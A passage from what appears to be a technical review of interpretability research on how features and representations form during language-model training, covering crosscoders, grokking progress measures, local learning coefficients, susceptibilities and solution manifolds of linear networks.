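| BLOOM | 6, 55 and 341 billion |

Each dictionary had 16,384 features. The tests concern the agreement of subject and verb. After "The octopi", for instance, the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has". The score is

$$m = \log p(\text{wrong}) - \log p(\text{correct}),$$

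and a feature's indirect effect (IE) is the increase in m when the researchers set its activation to zero. A positive effect means that removing the feature pushes the model towards the wrong verb. Testing thousands of features one at a time would be slow, so the group estimated all the effects together, using gradients at ten points between the actual activation and zero.

The relative indirect effect, RelIE, is the share of a feature's effect that falls at each checkpoint:

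$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i^{\,c} = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^{\,c}|}{\sum_{c'} |\mathrm{IE}_i^{\,c'}|} .$$

Effects of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4 give shares of 0.50, 0.17 and 0.33. The formula ignores the sign of an effect, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and hurts at another counts as shared between them.

For each checkpoint, the researchers took the ten features with the largest effects and described them from the passages that activated them most, without seeing their RelIE. Some of the Pythia features were:

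| The feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| "Woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific text | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

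Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the models' features shift from particular word pieces to general grammatical classes. Many of the most influential features persist from 4 to 286 billion tokens, but new ones keep appearing after accuracy levels off. In BLOOM, they find that features for single languages give way to shared ones. By 341 billion tokens, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese share more of their ten most influential features than they did earlier. Hindi and Arabic share fewer, and most of what Hindi shares is punctuation.

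The complete lists show a less clear move from specific to general features. In OLMo, a feature for nouns formed from verbs belongs to the earliest of the three checkpoints, while three of the features specific to the last checkpoint detect line breaks. One BLOOM feature responds to plural nouns in six languages, yet 83 percent of its effect falls at the first checkpoint and 3 percent at the last. With so few features per checkpoint, the move from specific to general is only a plausible tendency.

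The effects are better established. The group removed influential features one at a time and compared RelIE with the ratio of the resulting changes at two checkpoints. The rank correlation averaged 0.95 for both Pythia and OLMo. The relative lengths of the directions correlated less strongly, at 0.79 and 0.84, so length is only a rough guide to how much a model uses a feature.

The dictionaries also leave out a lot, including much of what the finished model relies on. Replacing Pythia's activations with their reconstructions raised its loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. The first increase is small partly because the model still predicts poorly at that stage.

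### How a shared feature can look new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways the L1 penalty can make a feature look new when it isn't.

The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature's activation is 1 whenever it is present, and its true direction at some checkpoint has length a. The crosscoder sets the length d to minimise $(a-d)^2 + \lambda d$, and the solution is

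$$d = \max(0,\; a - \lambda/2) .$$

With λ = 2, a feature whose true length is 0.9 at the earlier checkpoint and 5 at the later one gets lengths of 0 and 4. It looks new at the later checkpoint, although it was already present at the earlier one at nearly a fifth of its final strength.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one lasting feature as two. The loss penalizes a shared feature by its activation times the sum of the lengths of its early and late directions. The total penalty is the same for two features that are always active together, one with only the early direction and the other with only the late one. The loss therefore doesn't prevent the crosscoder from showing one feature disappearing and another appearing when neither happened.

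To find out how often this happens, Minder and colleagues compared a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights before and after training for chat. An L1 crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model. For each feature, they calculated the multiple of its contribution that best fitted the original model's activations, then divided it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is new, and a ratio near 1 means it was equally present before. They repeated the calculation on the part of the activations that the crosscoder had reconstructed, where a trace of the feature indicates decoupling, and on the part it had missed, where a trace indicates shrinkage. Most of the 3,176 features were not specific to the chat model.

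The proposed fix, BatchTopK, drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest feature activations in each batch of text. Without the penalty, nothing pushes the lengths towards zero, and a feature split in two takes up two of the limited places. After this change, most of the apparently new features passed the test.

The new features also accounted for more of the chat model's behaviour. Minder and colleagues ranked an equal number of BatchTopK features by how specific their lengths were to the chat model, and added the top half to the original model's activations. This reduced the difference from the chat model's predictions by 50 percent over roughly the first nine tokens of a reply, compared with 6 percent for the bottom half. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking by length did not identify the features that most reduced this difference.

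Bayazit and colleagues trained their crosscoders with an L1 penalty, which can shrink a feature's direction to zero at a checkpoint where the feature exists. RelIE doesn't correct for this, because it measures the effect of removing a feature through that same direction, so the measured effect is zero too. Some features that seem to belong only to the 4-billion-token or 286-billion-token checkpoint may therefore have existed earlier. The "woman" feature, whose effect nearly disappears and then returns, may have been present all along while other features represented the same information at 4 billion tokens. Running Minder's test on these dictionaries would show how many features really appear or disappear during training.

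### When features form

Three checkpoints are too few to show when a feature first appears. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) used 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models, from random initialization to the final step, 143,000. The largest dictionary, for the 160-million-parameter model, had 98,304 features, and a dictionary for the 6.9-billion-parameter model had 32,768.

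Their penalty levels off, so it is hardly greater for a large contribution than for a moderate one. That should reduce shrinkage, although the penalty still rises almost linearly for small contributions and could erase a feature while it is still weak. To check that length measures presence, the group trained a probe on each checkpoint's activations alone to predict where each feature was active. Across checkpoints, the probe's error and the direction's length had an average correlation of −0.87. This is good evidence that a feature is easier to read at checkpoints where its direction is longer.

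Most features followed one of two courses. One group, "initialization features", existed before any training. They weakened suddenly and recovered around step 128, then gradually faded. They mostly concerned individual tokens. Even a random network can tell tokens apart, so a feature can be easy to label without the network having learned it.

"Emergent features" mostly begin to form around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. This step lies between the first two Pythia checkpoints in the triplet that Bayazit and colleagues studied. Some features appear abruptly and others gradually. Most are present in more than 60 percent of the 32 checkpoints. Only 21 checkpoints fall at step 1,000 or later, so a feature that forms at that step has to last almost to the end of training to be present in more than 60 percent of them.

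The features' directions also turn sharply around step 1,000. A typical feature ends up almost at a right angle to its earlier direction, then rotates only slowly. Because so many features turn at the same time, part of this could be a rotation of the whole layer, with little change in how the features relate to one another. Comparing the angles between features before and after the turn would show whether this is the case.

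Ge and colleagues found the same two groups of features when they used Pythia models with other random seeds, a GPT-2 model, a different text collection, or half as many checkpoints, so the pattern is evidently not an accident of one run. Its timing might still depend on the training schedule, because Pythia's learning rate reaches its maximum at step 1,430.

### Whether complex features come later

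To test whether more complex features peak later, the group asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to rate the complexity of 100 random emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme), based on the ten passages that activated each feature most. Features that peaked later tended to have higher ratings. The correlation of 0.31 is statistically reliable but accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the ratings.

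Features that the group found by fixed rules appeared in a clearer order. Previous-token features, which respond to whatever follows a particular token, appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features respond when a token occurs for a second time and help predict the token that followed it the first time. They mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as did features that respond throughout a specific kind of context. This order fits earlier work on how models copy repeated text, which found that induction depends on information about the previous token.

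Ge and colleagues propose that pretraining consists of a statistical phase, in which the model learns how often tokens and pairs of tokens occur, and a feature-learning phase. Early in training, the model's predictions quickly approach these frequencies, and its loss nears the minimum possible for a model that uses only them. Fehlauer and colleagues found a similar early stage in Pythia, so the statistical phase has good support.

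For the second half, the group measured how far the features have to share directions. The dimensionality of feature i at a checkpoint is

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat d_i \cdot d_j)^2} ,$$

where $\hat d_i$ is $d_i$ scaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1, and two equally long features on the same line have ½ each. The total over all features first falls and then rises around the turning point, reaching about 70 percent of the 768 available dimensions in the smaller model. Ge and colleagues suggest that the original features become compressed to make room for new ones. This roughly parallels the early fall and rise in rank that Li and colleagues measured.

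However, the claim that features hardly form in the first phase depends on the method. A crosscoder is trained to find features that are rarely active. Knowledge of word frequencies affects the prediction for every token, so if the model represents it in directions that are always active, the crosscoder's dictionary will capture it poorly. The total dimensionality also depends on the size of the dictionary, and was lower for the larger model, which had the smaller dictionary.

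### From features to task performance

Ge and colleagues also estimated how much each feature in the smaller model contributes to particular tasks. One task was making a verb agree with its subject when a phrase separates them, as in "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns appeared first. Features for the phrase after the noun came later, including two that detect where such a phrase ends, one more accurately than the other. The features that contributed most changed during pretraining, so the model seems to replace parts of its solution to the same task.

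Removing a few dozen of the 98,304 features was enough to disrupt performance on this task, and keeping only a few dozen largely preserved it. Random features had much less effect. The result was weaker for sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to supply the recipient's name at the end. Removing the top features greatly reduced performance on these sentences, but keeping only those features didn't restore it.

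These interventions act on a model at one moment, so they show which features it uses at that moment, but not whether the formation of a feature caused accuracy to rise. Testing that would require preventing or delaying the feature during training and checking whether accuracy falls behind that of a normal run.

The model's output can also lag behind its features. He and colleagues show that a model takes time to learn the unembedding matrix, which produces the token scores. In Pythia's 6.9-billion-weight model, a probe could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512, while the model's choice between singular and plural verb forms was still at chance. Both RelIE and the effects that Ge and colleagues measure depend on output probabilities. A feature could therefore seem to emerge later than it did, because it could have almost no measured effect until the model has learned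 the unembedding matrix.

He and colleagues then trained 31-million-weight models that differed only in how fast the unembedding matrix learned. Quadrupling the matrix's learning rate moved the peak of its typical feature from step 128 to step 64, and quadrupling it again moved the peak to step 32. The output also caught up with the hidden layer sooner, while the final losses differed by at most 0.06. Halving the time over which the learning rate rises did not change when the features peaked. They ran each setting only once and the models were tiny, but similar experiments could test whether the turn at step 1,000 depends on the learning-rate schedule.

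### One feature or several in succession

A crosscoder computes one set of activations for all checkpoints, so a feature keeps essentially the same pattern of activity throughout training. If a model first responds to "-ists" and later to all plural nouns for people, the crosscoder must either fit both responses to one pattern or record two features. It can show a feature growing, changing direction and fading, but not gradually changing in meaning.

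Ge and colleagues found examples of this in their dictionaries. Three features respond to long passages of repeated text, each during a separate stretch of training, and each appears and disappears abruptly. They searched for similar directions in dictionaries of different sizes. After step 2,000, almost every checkpoint had exactly one such feature, but larger dictionaries went through more of them in succession. The number of features that appear and disappear therefore depends partly on dictionary size, which the researchers choose. Ge and colleagues consider such splits rare and find them mostly among features that are active often. They suggest that the model refines when the feature is active, which would justify separate entries.

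BatchTopK doesn't solve this problem. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a new feature from an old one whose activity pattern has shifted. Comparing the feature activity predicted from each checkpoint alone, as Ge and colleagues do with probes, would at least show which tokens the predictions differ on.

Feature labels are also uncertain because they are based on the passages that activate a feature most, which show only its strongest responses. A feature labelled "plural nouns for people" may respond weakly to many other words, and those weak responses may matter for the task. Several of the most influential features listed by Bayazit and colleagues have no label. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK to compare models of different designs, but still has a language model write the labels from the top passages. *Putting a Face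 to Forgetting* (2026) extends the tracking of directions to networks that learn one task after another, where the same question of identity arises.

The choice of checkpoints can matter as much as the size of the dictionary. He et al. fitted a crosscoder to the rows of the unembedding matrix, one per token, rather than to activations. In the 1-billion-weight Pythia model, 24 percent of the features peaked early and then decayed. When they fitted the dictionary only to checkpoints from step 256 onwards, that share fell to 0.02 percent.

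## Stages of training checked against known mechanisms

A crosscoder may show a feature appearing midway through training, but the result depends on the size of the dictionary and the choice of checkpoints. Researchers can check such findings more strictly in transformers small enough that they have worked out how the network computes its answers. They can then compare a stage on the training path with the mechanism that was forming at the time.

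In the cases below, the stages seen in the geometry show fairly well when a network began to work differently, but researchers nearly always needed other knowledge to identify what it had learned to compute.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition. The network receives two numbers a and b from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. For 100 and 30, which sum to 130, the answer is 17. It trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the rest served as test data.

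The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the test pairs for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data). After about 10,000 epochs, test accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent. Power and colleagues had reported this kind of sudden, late generalisation, known as grokking, in 2022.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out the method the trained network uses. Imagine a clock face with 113 positions. The number a corresponds to a turn of a/113 of the circle, and adding b means turning further. A full turn leads back to the start, so the remainder comes out automatically. The network uses five such circles, on which each step covers 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 positions instead of one. For a circle with step size k, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The calculation has three steps:

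1. The embedding, a table that turns each input number into a vector, supplies the sine and cosine of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$.
2. The middle of the network multiplies and combines these to get the sine and cosine of $w_k(a+b)$, the position of the sum. The cosine, for example, is the product of the two cosines minus the product of the two sines.
3. For each possible answer c, the output layer computes $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$ and adds up the results over the five circles.

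The cosine is 1 when c is the correct answer and smaller otherwise. For 100 + 30, three of the candidate answers get these scores if all the circles have equal weight (in the real network the weights differ):

| Step size k | c = 17 | c = 18 | c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
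| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The network needs more than one circle to rule out the wrong answer 25. On the circle with a step size of 14, that answer scores 0.998 because eight steps cover 112 positions, one short of a full turn.

This formula accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70 percent. Restricting the hidden layer to the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines halved the loss. With those ten directions removed, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. The features in this network are therefore pairs of directions, each holding a position on a circle.

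### The algorithm forms before the accuracy rises

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could look for them in earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the terms of the circle algorithm remain in the output, so it falls as the algorithm takes shape. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing the five frequencies. A network that has memorised its training pairs depends little on these frequencies, so excluded loss rises when it comes to depend on the algorithm instead.

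| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network therefore builds the algorithm gradually over about 8,000 epochs, while neither the training loss nor the test loss reveals it. The network improves suddenly when it removes what it had memorised. In the prediction space of the training pairs, its path would stay close to truth throughout the middle phase, even while it replaces a memorised table with a general method.

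Weight decay seems to drive the replacement. The sum of the squared weights falls during circuit formation and more sharply during cleanup. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, the networks did not grok. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a related account by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising and a generalising circuit compete and weight decay favours the more efficient one. That account also correctly predicted two new phenomena, "ungrokking" and "semi-grokking".

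The progress measures identify the change very precisely, but only because Nanda and colleagues already knew the finished network's mechanism. Restricted loss depends on five frequencies taken from that network, so nobody could have computed it during training. The group also could not predict when the test loss would drop. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers usually derive progress measures from a finished mechanism.

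A measure built for one mechanism may also miss another. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues found two algorithms in transformers trained on modular addition. One is like reading a clock, and the other, less familiar one is called the "Pizza" algorithm. Someone who assumed the wrong algorithm could easily misjudge how far a network had progressed.

### How degenerate the loss is

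Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the shape of the loss around each checkpoint to find stages without knowing the mechanism. Their paper, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, was later retitled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. Their main tool is the local learning coefficient, λ, which comes from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of models in which many weight settings do the same thing.

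Suppose that the weights w* have the lowest loss in their neighbourhood, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks,

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. If the loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, these settings fill a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If it is $w_1^4 + w_2^4$, the area shrinks only as the square root of ε, so λ = ½. Making ε 100 times smaller makes the area 100 times smaller in the first case and 10 times smaller in the second.

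| Loss near the point (0, 0) | λ |
|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | 1 |
| $100\,w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | 1 |
| $w_1^2$ (the second weight has no effect) | ½ |
| $w_1^4 + w_2^4$ | ½ |
| $w_1^2\, w_2^4$ | ¼ |

A low λ means that many nearby settings do almost as well. Hoogland and colleagues call such a point degenerate and treat the model there as simpler. As the second row shows, λ does not depend on how steeply the loss rises in a direction, as long as it rises as the square of the distance.

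No one can calculate this volume for a transformer, so the group estimates λ from samples:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left[\,\mathbb{E}_w\,\ell_n(w) - \ell_n(w^*)\right].$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the average loss on n examples, and β sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss. The average runs over weights w near the checkpoint, drawn with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right).$$

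The second term keeps the samples close to the checkpoint. The group draws them by starting at the checkpoint and taking gradient steps with random noise added. In a direction where the loss is quadratic, the noise raises the loss by about 1/(2nβ) on average. The increase is the same in a steeper direction, because the weights don't move as far along it. Multiplying by nβ gives ½ for each such direction. A direction where the loss is quartic contributes ¼, and an unused direction contributes nothing.

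The coefficient is a property of the weights, but renumbering the hidden units doesn't change it, so it avoids one of the problems with distances between weights. It doesn't measure how the network represents any particular input.

The theory requires w* to be a local minimum, which a checkpoint in the middle of training usually isn't. It also concerns Bayesian inference, whereas the networks learn by gradient descent. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) identifies this Bayesian perspective as a feature that distinguishes the approach from other attempts to explain learning. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a theoretical justification for inferring stages from the estimates. They rely instead on empirical evidence that the stages match changes they can confirm in other ways.

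### Five stages in a small language model

The group trained a transformer with about 3 million weights for 50,000 steps on varied text. It had two layers of eight attention heads and no other hidden layers. (An attention head passes information from earlier tokens to the current one.) They placed a boundary wherever the curve of the estimated coefficient levelled off, which gave five stages:

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in λ | What developed |
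|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Statistics of token pairs |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common longer phrases |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | Nothing identified |

If the loss were quadratic in all 3 million weights, λ would be about 1.5 million. The estimates change by much less than that. They also depend on the sampling settings, so changes between checkpoints are more informative than the values themselves.

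The last column comes from separate tests. The model's predictions were closest to the frequencies with which one token follows another in the text at the end of LM1, when their cross-entropy with those frequencies was 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value. Hoogland and colleagues compare this to learning the first modes in a linear network. To predict longer phrases, a model has to know the order of the tokens. Deleting the model's information about token positions made no difference to the loss until step 900, but raised it from then on. During LM2, the model also became much better at completing common phrases of three and four tokens.

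The tests for LM3 and LM4 rely on the induction circuit, a mechanism that Elhage, Olsson and colleagues had described in other transformers. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which the model receives as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and "D" then occurs again. A previous-token head in the first layer adds to each token some information about the one before it, so the representation of "urs" includes the information that it follows "D". An induction head in the second layer uses this information to attend from the second "D" to "urs", and raises the probability of "urs" as the next token.

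To test for induction heads, the group used sequences of random tokens in which A is followed by B and A returns later, and measured how much attention each head gave to B from the second A. Because the sequences are random, a head can't get a high score just by knowing common phrases. Heads in the first layer began to attend to the previous token during LM3. During LM4, the score began to rise for two heads, and the model's predictions started to benefit much more from earlier text. This is strong evidence that induction heads form during LM4.

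The evidence linking LM2 to phrase learning is weaker. Hoogland and colleagues tested for phrases because they are a natural next step after token pairs, and they don't rule out other developments in the same stage. They also can't explain why λ falls during LM3, and they found no significant change in LM5, the longest stage. Stage boundaries don't show when a mechanism began to form, either. Near the start of LM2, thousands of steps before their attention patterns changed, the heads that later make up the induction circuit started to share directions, so that one could read what another had written.

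The coefficient can reveal a change that barely shows in the loss. In a second experiment, the group trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from examples within a sequence and apply it to a new input. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, one model's loss fell by only 0.12, but its λ fell by 56. Meanwhile, many of the weights in its normalisation layers went to zero, so other weights that act through them had little or no effect. This kind of degeneracy lowers λ. The model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. The stages came in the same order in other runs, although their boundaries shifted slightly.

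### Turning points in the output path

Hoogland and colleagues also looked for stages in the path of the model's outputs. At each checkpoint, they combined the model's output scores on a fixed set of inputs into one vector, then applied PCA to these vectors. A sharp turn in the plotted path, or a stretch that circles around a fixed point, may indicate a change in what the model is learning. For the language model, they found such patterns at steps 7,000 and 17,700, close to the boundaries at 6,500 and 17,000. The two methods measure different things, so their agreement gives some support for those boundaries. They found no such patterns corresponding to the boundaries at 900 and 8,500.

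PCA can produce convincing curves from nothing. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, prove that a long random walk in many dimensions has most of its variance in the first few components. Plotting any two of them against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the smooth looping figure that two sine waves trace. In the limit, the k-th component holds a share of $6/(\pi^2 k^2)$. The shares for the two kinds of transformer are not very different:

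| Component | Random walk | Language model | Linear-rule model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 61% | 56% | 65% |
| Second | 15% | 15% | 8% |
| Third | 7% | 7% | 5% |

The language model's loss was falling, so it was not moving at random. But three large components are not evidence of three meaningful directions, and a turn in the plot is not by itself evidence of a stage. Hoogland and colleagues make the same point and treat Lissajous curves as the default expectation.

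Known solutions to a task can give meaning to the axes of such a plot. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained transformers to infer linear rules from examples. Each transformer had a different number of rules in its training data, ranging from one to 32,768, with an unlimited number for the last. A model can solve this task with ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any rule, or by memorising the rules in its training data and combining them according to how well each fits the examples. Memorising is more accurate than ridge regression on the training rules but less accurate on new ones.

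The group applied PCA to the output paths of all the models together, and only then placed the two ideal solutions on the plot. The second component tracked the difference between them. With an intermediate number of rules, the paths bent towards ridge regression and later turned towards the memorised solution. The loss on new rules first fell and then rose again, which confirmed this. So PCA found an important axis without using the two solutions, but the researchers needed the equations of both to interpret it. The first two components explained only 27.5 percent of the variance, so the models must also have differed in ways that this plot doesn't show.

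Carroll and colleagues explain the detour as a changing trade-off between loss and complexity, which favors the simpler but less accurate solution early in training and the more accurate one later. They support this with estimates of the local learning coefficient for the competing solutions.

### A structure that nobody was looking for

The induction circuit and ridge regression were both known before they were seen in these plots. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) returned to the 3-million-weight language model and found something previously unknown.

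They start with a measure called susceptibility. Take one attention head C and one token y that follows a context x, and make many small random changes to the head's weights. The susceptibility is

$$\chi^{C}_{xy} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\left[\,\text{rise in overall loss},\; \ell_{xy} - L\,\right],$$

where $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token and L is the average loss over all text. Suppose that three changes raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the loss on the token by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Damage to the head then hurts this token more than most, the covariance is 0.013, and the susceptibility is −0.013. A negative value suggests that the head helps to predict the token, and a positive one that it works against it.

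The model has 16 heads, so each token in its context becomes a point with 16 coordinates. Wang and colleagues plot these points using UMAP, a method for flattening them that is designed to keep close neighbours together. They colour each point by its category, using eight categories defined beforehand, such as word endings, numbers, induction patterns and spacing. At the end of training, the cloud of points is long and thin with striped colours, and they call it the "rainbow serpent".

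The serpent is thin because one component accounts for 95 percent of the variance. Along this component, all the heads help or oppose the same tokens. The second component involves mainly the heads of the induction circuit. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, its share of the variation among induction tokens rose from 2.3 to 6.4 percent, and the serpent visibly thickened as these tokens moved to one side. This matches the timing of LM4, so the method passes this check against a known mechanism.

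The next most obvious change was in spaces and line breaks. By step 9,000, a cluster of these tokens had separated from the main body, which it later rejoined as a "spacing fin". The tokens in the fin are mostly spaces that follow other spaces, and the further out a token lies, the more spaces come before it, sometimes hundreds. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model develops some structure for telling spaces apart and counting them. Nobody had noticed this structure, although the model had already been the subject of several papers. The fin began to form during LM2 and LM3, the stages that Hoogland and colleagues had linked to phrases and previous-token heads. Their tests had detected real changes in those stages but missed the fin.

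The fin is unlikely to be an artefact of UMAP. The cluster stayed separate at different values of UMAP's main setting, and the average susceptibilities, which do not involve UMAP, also change steadily with the number of preceding spaces. The overall shape and its development were very similar in four training runs.

It is much less certain that the model counts spaces. Another space is easier to predict after twenty spaces than after two, so susceptibilities might change with the number of spaces simply because the prediction gets easier. To separate these explanations, one could use text in which the correct continuation depends on the exact number of spaces, such as indented code in some programming languages, and look for heads whose removal destroys the model's ability to predict it. Wang and colleagues say they have no full account of the mechanism.

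The geometry therefore revealed the fin before anyone knew to look for it, although spacing was already one of the eight colour-coded categories, which helped. The researchers worked out what set the fin apart by reading the tokens in it. A structure that cut across all eight categories would have been harder to see. The fin may also be less important in other models, because the tokeniser used here produces unusually many separate spaces. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the method works for larger models. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) applies the same theory to models hundreds of times the size.

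*Embryology of a Language Model* only observes training, while *Patterning* (2026) intervenes in it. *Patterning* reweights the training data, guided by the second component of the susceptibilities, to make the induction circuit of a small language model form earlier or later. This is better evidence that the component is connected with the circuit than any plot. The paper also reports stunting the spacing fin and growing a similar one for delimiters such as brackets. These experiments test whether susceptibilities respond to changes in the training data, so they show that the data can control the fin, but not that the model uses the fin to count.

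## Networks with the same function and different geometry

Suppose a hidden layer responds to one input with (1, 0) and to another with (0, 1). The cosine similarity of these responses, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, is 0. Adding a third unit that responds 3 to both inputs, with its outgoing weights set to zero, leaves the network's output the same for every input. But the responses become (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), with an inner product of 9 and a squared length of 10 each, so their similarity rises to 0.9.

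Subtracting each unit's average would remove this change, because the new unit responds equally to both inputs. But it wouldn't help if the ignored unit responded differently to different inputs. For example, suppose a layer responds (1, 0) to a cat and a dog and (0, 1) to a truck and a car. We then add an ignored unit that responds 6 to the cat and the truck, which are outdoors, and 0 to the dog and the car, which are indoors. The cat's distance is now 6 from the dog and 1.4 from the truck. By Angular CKA, the new geometry is 87 degrees from the old one, out of a maximum of 90.

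A path through representation space can therefore reveal what a network computes only to the extent that something prevents changes like these.

### The solution manifold of a linear network

For two-layer linear networks, Braun and colleagues worked out exactly how much the hidden layer can vary across the solution manifold, the set of all weight settings that solve a task equally well. They describe this manifold without assuming anything about the data or the training method.

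In a very small example, a network has two inputs, one hidden unit and one output. The weights from the inputs are $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the outgoing weight is v. During training the first input is always 1, the second is always 0, and the correct output is 1. The error is zero whenever $v w_1 = 1$, and $w_2$ can be anything. The solution manifold is a surface in the three-dimensional space of weights, and Braun and colleagues distinguish four classes of solution on it:

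| Class | What it minimises, besides the training error | Weights in the example |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | $v w_1 = 1$, any $w_2$ |
| Least squares | The size of the whole input–output map | $v w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 0$ |
| Minimum representation norm | Squared hidden activations plus squared outgoing weights | $w_1 = v = \pm 1$, any $w_2$ |
| Minimum weight norm | The sum of all squared weights | $w_1 = v = \pm 1$, $w_2 = 0$ |

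In the first two classes, the hidden response to the training input can be any number except 0. In the last two, it must be 1 or −1, and both values give the same Gram matrix.

The same division holds in larger networks. Let $USV^\top$ be the singular value decomposition of the least-squares map from inputs to outputs. In the first two classes, the hidden response to a training input x is

$$h = Q\sqrt{S}\,V^\top x + \Gamma P x .$$

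The first term contains the information needed to compute the output, and Q can rotate and stretch it in any way that loses none of it. In the second term, P picks out the part of the input that varies in the data but is irrelevant to the task. Γ can feed this part into the hidden layer in any way, as long as the outgoing weights can cancel whatever it adds to the output.

To show how much freedom this leaves, the group used a task in which the network learns where items belong in a hierarchy, and found a solution whose hidden responses form the shape of an elephant. The Gram matrix of these responses is highly structured, but the structure is unrelated to the hierarchy.

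Solutions in the two minimum-norm classes can't do this. Their hidden layers are unique up to a rotation or reflection, so all solutions in a class have the same Gram matrix. For the minimum representation norm, the formula implies that this matrix is the matrix square root of the Gram matrix of the fitted outputs, so items with similar outputs get similar hidden responses. For the minimum weight norm, the matrix also depends on input statistics. If the inputs are whitened, the two classes coincide, and a linear network that starts from small, balanced weights approaches their geometry as it learns.

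This link implies that one could calculate the hidden layer's geometry from the outputs alone where that geometry reflects the task most faithfully.

Braun and colleagues also simulated random walks on the solution manifold, changing the weights while keeping the training outputs fixed. For least-squares solutions, the correlation between two networks' Gram matrices fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. For minimum-norm solutions, the correlation stayed constant, but it was below 1 when one network minimised the representation norm and the other the weight norm. They also used linear regression to predict one network's hidden responses from another's. How well this worked depended mainly on the classes of the two solutions, and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function.

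### Why weight noise matters and input noise does not

Networks might tend toward task-related geometry because it makes them more robust. Braun and colleagues prove that it improves robustness to one kind of noise but not to another, and the example with one hidden unit shows why.

Compare the solution $w_1 = v = 1$ with the lopsided solution $w_1 = 10$, $v = 0.1$, with $w_2 = 0$ in both. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the first input passes through the product $v w_1 = 1$, so both networks have an average squared error of 0.01. If the same noise affects the weights $w_1$ and v instead, the average squared error is

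$$\sigma^2(w_1^2 + v^2) + \sigma^4 ,$$

which is about 0.02 for the balanced solution and 1.00 for the lopsided one. A disturbance of the small outgoing weight does great damage because the hidden activation is large.

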